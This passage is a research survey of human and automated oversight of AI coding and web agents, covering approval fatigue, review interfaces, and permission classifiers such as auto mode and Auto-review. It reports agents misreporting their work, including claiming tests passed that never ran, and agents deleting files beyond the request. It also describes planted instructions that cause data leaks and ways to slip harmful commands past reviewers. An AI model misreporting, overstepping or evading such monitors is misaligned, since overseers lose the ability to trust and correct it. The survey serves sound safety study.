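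The main objection to the argument by Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent requests permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. They answer that tired people don't read explanations either, and may trust a system more just because it offers them. These are reasonable answers, but much of the paper's evidence comes from medicine, essay writing and older kinds of automation. The paper contains no experiment showing that its remedies would help overseers catch a larger share of an agent's dangerous actions. It also cites signs that users dislike systems that make them think harder.

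Anthropic and Willison draw the opposite conclusion and would leave routine approval to software. The evidence so far supports this for commands like those in the August experiment. A reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven provides little protection and loses time on the other prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited supply, so that sending a person every action can be less safe than sending fewer.

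The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for whatever needs no human judgement, and limits within which an agent may act without asking. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The remaining dispute is about how good people could become at the decisions left to them. Yan's participants blocked well over half of the unrequested actions when they read short descriptions in plain language, so 13.6% is not a natural limit. But they reviewed only 18 actions, on one occasion. Nobody has shown that a person can keep up that rate for months while a second model handles nearly all the other decisions, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

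### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act nevertheless relies on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure, so the article would cover an agent that screens job applicants but usually not an ordinary coding agent.

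As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, overseers must be able to:

- monitor the system for anomalies;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the system's output;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene in the system's operation.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

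People can meet some of these requirements if the software allows it. A working stop button lets someone interrupt a system, and a program that holds each action for approval lets someone refuse it. It is much more doubtful that people can detect anomalies, given how many dangerous commands the testers approved after being shown them. Staying alert to automation bias may be hardest. Most of the analysts who followed their agent's coin flips didn't mention the agent's influence, and the developers who knew most about agents' security problems were not the ones who checked most carefully.

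The article also doesn't set a minimum detection rate. It requires that a system enable people to oversee it, so a provider could supply clear instructions, warnings and a stop button without knowing whether overseers catch 14% or 90% of dangerous outputs. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anybody acts on it. But two inattentive reviewers who each missed 86% of dangerous actions would together still miss about 75%, even if their errors were independent.

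## What does an approval prompt leave out?

An approval prompt may leave out the fact that makes an action dangerous, so a reviewer who reads every word can still approve something harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, for example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

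The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A careful reviewer would probably approve the email, and the raw rows would leave the company.

A *local violation* is visible in the proposed action, such as an email to a forbidden recipient. A *cumulative violation* is visible only when somebody relates the action to earlier steps. To stop the agent from emailing the file, the reviewer would need to know what the user ruled out, what the agent put in the file and what it is about to do with the file. An ordinary prompt covers only the last of these. Reviewing the earlier steps as well might not help, since copying rows from one local file to another is harmless in itself. The problem can also arise without an attacker, because an agent that misunderstood "totals" could produce the same file and the same prompt.

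### Four versions of the same prompt

The paper tested whether a better prompt leads to better decisions. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each approved or denied 12 actions involving email, documents or purchasing. Half the actions broke the user's restrictions. Twenty people used each of four interfaces, for a total of 960 decisions.

The first interface gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original restrictions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the action. It quoted the restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it linked the pending action to relevant earlier steps, for example by stating that the attachment "was built from raw invoice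 rows". Reviewers could open the log entries behind this statement, but they had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the restriction.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restrictions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
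| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and it is uncertain whether rearranging those facts helped further. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for the type and length of the task, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore be no safer than the log, although it does seem quicker to use.

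It also didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these with each interface, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files. Half the actions were violations, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than people who rarely see a dangerous action.

### Better decisions take longer

The earlier queue calculations used the ledger's median time of 33 seconds per review. If these medians are treated as averages, a reviewer can answer about 221 requests an hour with the short description but only 108 with the ledger.

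Suppose one reviewer receives 200 requests an hour. With the short description, the reviewer can just about keep up and lets through 55% of the dangerous actions. With the ledger, the reviewer has time for only 108 requests and lets through 24% of the dangerous actions among them. If the company holds back the other 92, the agents come to a stop. If it allows them without a check, about 59% of all dangerous actions get through, slightly more than with the short description.

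With these figures, the ledger lets through fewer dangerous actions only below about 183 requests an hour. At 100 an hour, the reviewer can use it for every request, and the miss rate stays at 24%. So a more informative prompt is most useful when people receive few requests. More reviewers would also help, at twice the labour cost per request.

### The software behind the ledger

The participants saw correct statements about consequences. In real use, software would have to work out those consequences. The paper tested a monitor that does this, but separately and without human reviewers.

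The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls instead of relying on the agent's description of them. For every file the agent writes, the monitor lists the data the agent used and its sources, so report.csv remains linked to the raw invoice rows whatever the file is called. A file of totals would also be linked to those rows, so the monitor must also check what the agent did with them. It then compares the pending action with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

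Of 120 test cases with a violation, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Of 120 harmless cases, it wrongly flagged five and returned "unknown" for two. It flagged 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier steps, it flagged only 20% of the cumulative violations.

The researchers also let the monitor block actions by itself. This reduced the number of attacked runs in which an agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one small open model, and from 58 to 7 of 120 for another. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These are good results, but the cases came from only 24 scripted attack templates, and the monitor had a complete record. When part of the record was missing, it flagged 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of harmless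 tasks completed to 77%.

If the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer sees a summary that shows no violation, which could be more misleading than a prompt with no summary. The paper proposes testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries, but doesn't run the test.

### Commands and their effects

A prompt can also leave out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The damage was permanent in 40% of the reports that stated whether the user could recover.

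User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). The reports show how prompts fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use, because people mostly report what goes wrong.

The prompts showed commands instead of their effects. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both the old and new words. The command changed only one word, but the user had to decipher the code to see that. A short command can be just as hard to judge, since a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains. In general, approving a command doesn't determine everything that happens when it runs.

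Zhong and colleagues propose moving the check to the *filesystem*, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. Their version, YoloFS, does three things:

- It keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and lists the files that changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and go back.
- It asks the user before the agent opens certain files, such as those containing login keys, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.

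The user therefore answers questions about particular files and reviews the accumulated changes at the end.

To test this, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in one task, by stopping to ask the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including when a deployment script deleted the source code. But the real files stayed intact while the changes awaited review.

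A program answered the prompts in place of users, so it is unknown whether a person would catch those three. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was almost the same.

A filesystem of this kind would have helped in the September incident, because the deletion of 48,218 live files would have remained provisional. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was on another company's servers. Nor could it undo an email, which takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

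### Should people approve steps, plans or results?

Instead of approving each step, a person can approve a plan before the agent starts or review the accumulated changes at the end. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers, participants drafted plans with their agents and reviewed finished work, but also set limits in advance and watched the agents work.

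| A person approves | What the person can see | What may be missing | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step | The exact command and its arguments | Earlier steps, and often the effects | When an earlier step has already done the harm |
| A plan | The goal and the general approach | Exact arguments, and later departures from the plan | Seldom, but it may be too early to know the relevant facts |
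| A result | The finished work | How the agent produced it, and side effects elsewhere | After any irreversible action |

In the invoice example, the plan would be to add up the invoices and send the totals to the auditor. The user would be right to approve this plan, because the agent departs from it only later. A user who reviewed the result would find the mistake, but the auditor would already have the rows. Only the request to send the email comes at the right time, and the reviewer can catch the mistake then only if they can see what is in the file or where it came from.

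#### Plans

Reading a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding before the agent wastes time on it, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the arguments of a later action.

People may also be poor judges of plans. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) summarises research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not consistently improve the plans. Some users accepted convincing but wrong suggestions, and some introduced new errors while trying to help. Involving them while the agent carried out the plan was more useful.

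The agent may not follow the approved plan either. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that wrote a plan and then worked step by step. They counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its steps in order, even with extra actions in between. On software repairs, the agents kept 12% to 25% of their plans, depending on the model. They kept 42% to 68% on one set of website tasks and 28% to 45% on another. The agents kept long plans least often. On software repairs, one model kept 48% of its shortest plans but only 4% of those with more than ten steps.

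An agent should sometimes depart from its plan, for example when it finds a file missing. But a person who approves the original plan learns little about what the agent does afterwards. Software can enforce the order of the steps, as Oota and colleagues' own system does. Enforcing the order wouldn't have prevented the invoice leak, because sending a file to the auditor was part of the plan.

#### Results

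Results are attractive to review because there are fewer of them and a person can compare them with the original request. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch an agent's errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) observed this in 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways the available checks didn't reveal. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

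Such defects are easy to construct. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced 500 changes to test AI monitors. Each made a program behave differently from its documentation while its existing tests still passed. In one illustration, a program that should count only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning, which changes what its score measures.

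Many users start their review with the agent's own report, which covers little of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. Reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a report's incompleteness is not a useful sign that the code needs correcting.

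The reports could also mislead. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps in their stated plans, and the further they departed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than what they had done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run them. A user who approved the plan and then read such a report could easily conclude that the agent had followed it.

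#### Easier logs and false confidence

Users can check an agent's *trace*, the step-by-step record of what it did, but traces are often long and tedious to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, on making traces easier to check.

In the first study, participants used an existing web agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and participants noticed it three of those times.

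The second study compared several summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized only 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the process, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. Any summary of steps has this weakness, because an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still misread a price. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough.

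For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Participants who rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73%, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

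The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the participant still saw a check mark. The Consent Ledger's monitor avoids this particular problem by recording the tool calls themselves. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the results are a reason to measure accuracy directly rather than infer it from speed or satisfaction.

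#### Checks along the way

A person can also check an agent's work at a few points during a task. Suppose an agent makes one mistake in a 30-step task, equally likely at any step, and has to redo every step from the mistake onward. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 15.5 steps on average. If the user checks after every ten steps and always spots the mistake, the average falls to 5.5, and the user makes at most two extra checks.

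Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that chooses when users should check an agent's work to minimise total time, including the time to find and correct errors. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. But the model minimises time rather than harm. Steps can only be redone if the agent can undo them, so a check just after an irreversible action comes too late to prevent it, even if the schedule is otherwise efficient.

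*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates plan review from step confirmation. The user previews the plan before anything consequential happens, then separately confirms any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope before it runs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes organising the whole review around the user's "mandate", their expectations of how the agent should do the task. The user would oversee changes to the mandate instead of individual actions. In the invoice example, the mandate includes "summary totals only", so the user would need to be told about the raw rows before the agent sends the file.

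## Can software choose which actions a person sees?

A careful review takes half a minute or more, and people miss more problems as the number of prompts grows, so it makes sense to show them only the actions that need their judgement. *Escalation* means passing an action to a person instead of letting software decide. In the simplest scheme, software gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the action run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise asks a person.

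### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, assigns a penalty of 1 to stopping a harmless action, 5 to letting a non-catastrophic action run without the approval it needs, and 50 to letting a catastrophic action run. If an action is catastrophic with probability p and otherwise harmless, letting it run has an expected penalty of 50p, while asking a person has a penalty of 1 either way. Asking is therefore better whenever p is above 2%.

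This assumes that the person always decides correctly. If the person stops only a share s of the dangerous actions, asking prevents only that share of the damage, so the threshold rises to 1/(50s). For a reviewer who stops 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold is about 15%. A less attentive reviewer should therefore see only the riskier actions.

When danger is rare, most escalations will be false alarms even if the scorer is good. Suppose it escalates 90% of dangerous actions and only 1% of harmless ones:

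| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions escalated | Harmless actions escalated | False alarms among escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |

With ten dangerous actions, the reviewer answers 109 requests instead of 10,000, which takes about an hour at 33 seconds each. Roughly one request in 12 is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before the filtering. That should help somewhat, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the reviewer will still approve about 11 of every 12 requests, and will never see one of the ten dangerous actions because the filter misses it.

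### Can asking more often make an agent less safe?

Turan tested a scorer on 125 actions by coding agents, most chosen to be hard. The actions included installing a package, running a deletion command disguised by encoding, and deleting a folder that looks important but can be safely deleted. Working alone, Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a small language model scored the rest from 0 to 100.

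The scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost every action. A ratio below 50 to 1 would have let more actions run without escalation.

The labels themselves are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. *Fleiss' kappa* measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

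kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement scores 1, and chance-level agreement scores 0. The three roles scored 0.52, about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less than three versions of one model do, but if they disagree nearly as much, a scorer's miss rate depends partly on who wrote the labels.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The chance that the reviewer judges a request correctly is:

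r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's accuracy is 100% up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. If the software escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer judges nearly half of them with 20% accuracy.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if everything is escalated |
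|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating every action is less safe than escalating about two thirds of them. But this result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The formula also assumes a reviewer who is perfect at first, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. It has no term for rest, so a reviewer in the model who takes a break after 25 requests comes back just as tired.

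Even at the safest shares, the scorer lets many dangerous actions through without showing them to a person. A better scorer would help at every capacity, but when Turan replaced the small model with a stronger one, the improvement was slight.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used automated reviewer. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As Anthropic described auto mode in March, a tool call goes through these steps:

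1. The program runs calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and calls that the user's own narrow rules allow. It sets aside rules so broad that they would allow any Python program.
2. It also runs edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse these through the project's version history.
3. It sends everything else to a *classifier*, a second language model that first gives a one-word answer on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
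4. If the answer is yes, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier's decision, or the results of earlier calls, which could contain instructions planted in a web page. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether that ID came from a database or the agent made it up.

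Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted. The fast filter alone stopped 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the slower step cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the slower step lets through about 810 more harmless actions and one more dangerous one.

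The 17% represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent decides to overwrite the shared version history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions, but the drawbacks of each outweighed its benefits.

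The company has since added stricter rules for some actions. The classifier is now meant never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, even if the user asks. It also receives information about whether a destination is public or private before the agent uploads code there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### OpenAI's reviewer

Codex's counterpart, Auto-review, reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 713 of the 720 such actions in OpenAI's internal sample and refused the other seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With Auto-review, sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

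According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the results of earlier tool calls, and it can look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

The reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases in which agents overstepped their task. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

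Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The results are weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because the attacks succeeded against Claude models only 0.09% of the time without any reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to block. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded with the sandbox and reviewer switched off, so those safeguards apparently stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

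### Why published miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Two other tests of auto mode had very different results. In one, the British company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across seen and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

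*Measuring the Permission Gate* instead used 128 ordinary requests with vague limits, such as cleaning up stale files, cancelling old jobs or deleting old branches. Each environment contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were file edits inside the project. For example, when an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the list of files. Of these edits, 51 affected something off limits, and all of them went ahead.

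In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third agent, Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached each product's reviewer.

| Dangerous or forbidden actions in the test | Auto mode's miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% |
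| Synthetic attacks in real sessions (Apollo Research, second round) | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| 52 real actions beyond the request (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| Vague requests, reviewed actions only (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| Vague requests, reviewed actions only (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 70% |
| Vague requests, including unreviewed file edits (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 81% |

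The miss rates in this table don't establish a ranking or a trend, because a miss rate depends on the mix of dangerous actions as well as on the checker. For example, a checker might miss 5% of blatantly dangerous commands and 70% of actions that are wrong only because of a limit nobody mentioned. It would miss 11.5% of all cases if nine in ten were blatant and the rest were of the second kind, but 63.5% if only one in ten were blatant. Predicting the rate for a particular user would require knowing that user's mix, which none of these tests measured.

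The tests also used different versions of auto mode, and the same version can classify the same action differently from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues had only 24 forbidden actions from Claude Code. They ran its classifier on these actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### When the user never stated the limit

The other two products in the study by Yang and colleagues did worse. Codex's reviewer approved 93% of the forbidden actions and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Both stopped permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, so on these tasks their decisions were no better than blocking at random.

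However, most of the "misses" were cases that no reviewer could have judged from the information it had. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of work tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that were in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

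Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files that were owned by "alex" and belonged to a certain component. They gave the reviewers the same actions again. Miss rates for the three products fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarm rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents themselves received the longer requests, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

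A stronger reviewer model was not a substitute for that sentence. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger model missed slightly more. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second step, which the program treats as a block. On another set of tasks, the number of harmless actions Claude Code stopped rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 with the stronger model.

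Even when the limits are clear, a reviewer may lack the information to apply them. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, for example, while the reviewer has to know who owns the job. When several models were given the same test, with the limits stated, reviewers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the earlier tool results and 4% with them. Auto mode withholds these results from its classifier to protect against planted instructions, but the classifier sometimes needs them. Codex's reviewer had a different weakness, in that it sometimes recognised that the user hadn't authorised an action but approved it anyway because the possible damage seemed small.

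*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) found that small models built to make such decisions also benefit from having the rules spelled out. A model from Perplexity caught 86% of violations when given only definitions of the rules. Adding examples raised that to 98.5% and lowered its false alarm rate from 1.1% to 0.4%.

These results are encouraging, but Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the answer key, so the limits in them were complete and correct. Real users forget things, and may not think of a colleague's files until an agent has deleted them.

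### Should the software block or ask?

Software that flags an action can either block it or ask a person to decide. Blocking is often safer. In the August experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, so asking them about those commands would have undone most of the protection. They might have been more careful if they had seen only flagged commands, but the experiment didn't test this.

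Under either arrangement, the overall miss rate is at least as high as the software's, because the person never sees the actions the software lets through. If the software misses 10% of dangerous actions and the person approves half of the 90% it escalates, 55% get through.

Asking the user makes more sense when the software lacks a fact that the user knows, such as whose files the agent may delete. The best time to ask is before the work starts, when one answer can cover hundreds of actions. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the limits are unclear, but they didn't measure how often this would interrupt people.

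Software can check every action that reaches it without tiring, but it may miss the same problems the agent misses. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model to propose actions and to review them, so whatever misled the agent could easily mislead the reviewer.

Some attacks also leave little for a reviewer to notice. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but the helper steals data. Willison doubts any version of auto mode could protect against this.

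OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Anthropic said in March that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for users who do check every action carefully, and it still advises manual review of high-stakes changes.

Some companies therefore use the type of action, not just a score, to decide what a person reviews. Vorwerck reports that before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer Kai Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Zhou now uses auto mode for coding but still checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents. A ban works even when the classifier has misjudged the risk, but it also blocks harmless uses of the command.

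### Judging clicks

A command contains some description of what it does, but a click on a web page may be only a position on the screen. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to label the risk of 4,939 possible actions on 193 websites. Following a link was safe, adding an item to a shopping cart was low risk, and sending an email or deleting an account was high risk. In the proposed system, users decide whether the agent should stop for low-risk actions or only for high-risk ones.

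The leading models of mid-2025 put fewer than 60% of the actions in the right category and recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. After training on the labelled examples, a small open model reached 80% and 76% on those two measures. Newer models may do better without such training, but a quarter of high-risk actions would be far too many to miss when an agent can spend money.

Many errors came from judging a button by its label. Models rated a click on "Checkout" as high risk, although it doesn't necessarily place an order. They also flagged filling in a passport application, although nothing happens until the user presses "Submit". A person who gets an alert at every harmless step of a form may well stop reading them before the important one arrives.

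In other cases, the danger depends on what else is on the computer. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took ordinary desktop tasks and added hazards, such as extra files that a careless shortcut would overwrite. The instructions stayed the same, and every task could still be finished safely. The best reviewer classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, but it did much worse on actions from the hazardous tasks.

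Adding a reviewer also made little difference to the outcome of whole tasks. An agent finished 28 of 45 tasks safely with or without the best reviewer. The reviewer reduced the number finished unsafely from 17 to 15, a change small enough to be due to chance. Recognising a risky click requires knowing what the click will do, and Zheng and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a world model of websites to predict this.

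## How is an action tried out before it is carried out?

A dry run gives a human or automated reviewer evidence of effects that a command or button label doesn't show. There are four main kinds. A tool can compute a preview of its own changes. The agent can act on a copy of the system. A language model can simulate the tools by generating their replies. A learned world model can predict the results of several possible actions so the agent can choose between them. The preview is the most exact of these, and the world model is the most general.

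Suppose an agent proposes a command that deletes one customer's orders from before 2021. The command is a single line, but it has three effects:

- The database deletes 1,200 orders.
- The database also adds an entry to a queue. A separate program reads the queue and emails the customer to say that the company has erased their data.
- The finance team's monthly report divides each customer's sales this year by their sales in 2020. With the old orders gone, it divides by zero and stops.

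The user who asked for the clean-up expects only the deletion.

### Previews that the tool computes itself

Terraform, a program from the company HashiCorp, sets up servers and networks from a written description. Before it changes anything, it can compare the description with what already exists and list what it would create, alter or delete. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that making this list doesn't change any resources.

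The user can save the plan to a file and have Terraform carry it out later. An unsaved plan is only "speculative". According to HashiCorp, the command that makes the changes then generates a new plan by default and asks for approval again. The new plan can differ from the old one if something has changed in the meantime, so approval is most useful when it applies to a saved plan.

A database can preview a deletion with a transaction:

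1. The program opens a transaction and runs the deletion inside it.
2. It counts the rows that have changed in each table.
3. It rolls the transaction back, and the database discards the changes.

In the example, the preview shows exactly 1,200 orders, because the database has applied the real command to the real data. But no email appears, because the rollback removes the queue entry before the mailing program can read it. A program that checks the queue table before rolling back would find the entry, but not the text of the email. The finance report is outside the database, so the preview doesn't show that it will break.

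The preview reliably shows what the tool would change in its own records, provided nothing else changes before the action is carried out. It doesn't show how other programs would react. The trial can also have real effects if the tool's design isn't suited to trial runs. For example, if the database contacted the mail server directly during the deletion, the trial would send the customer a real email, and the rollback couldn't recall it.

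The trial takes about as long as the deletion plus the time to undo it, and requires almost nothing else. But a database may lock the affected rows during a trial, so a large trial can delay other users. Many tools offer no preview.

### Execution on a copy

A copy can include several programs, so it can show how they affect each other. The procedure is roughly:

1. Take a snapshot of the data and load it into a separate system.
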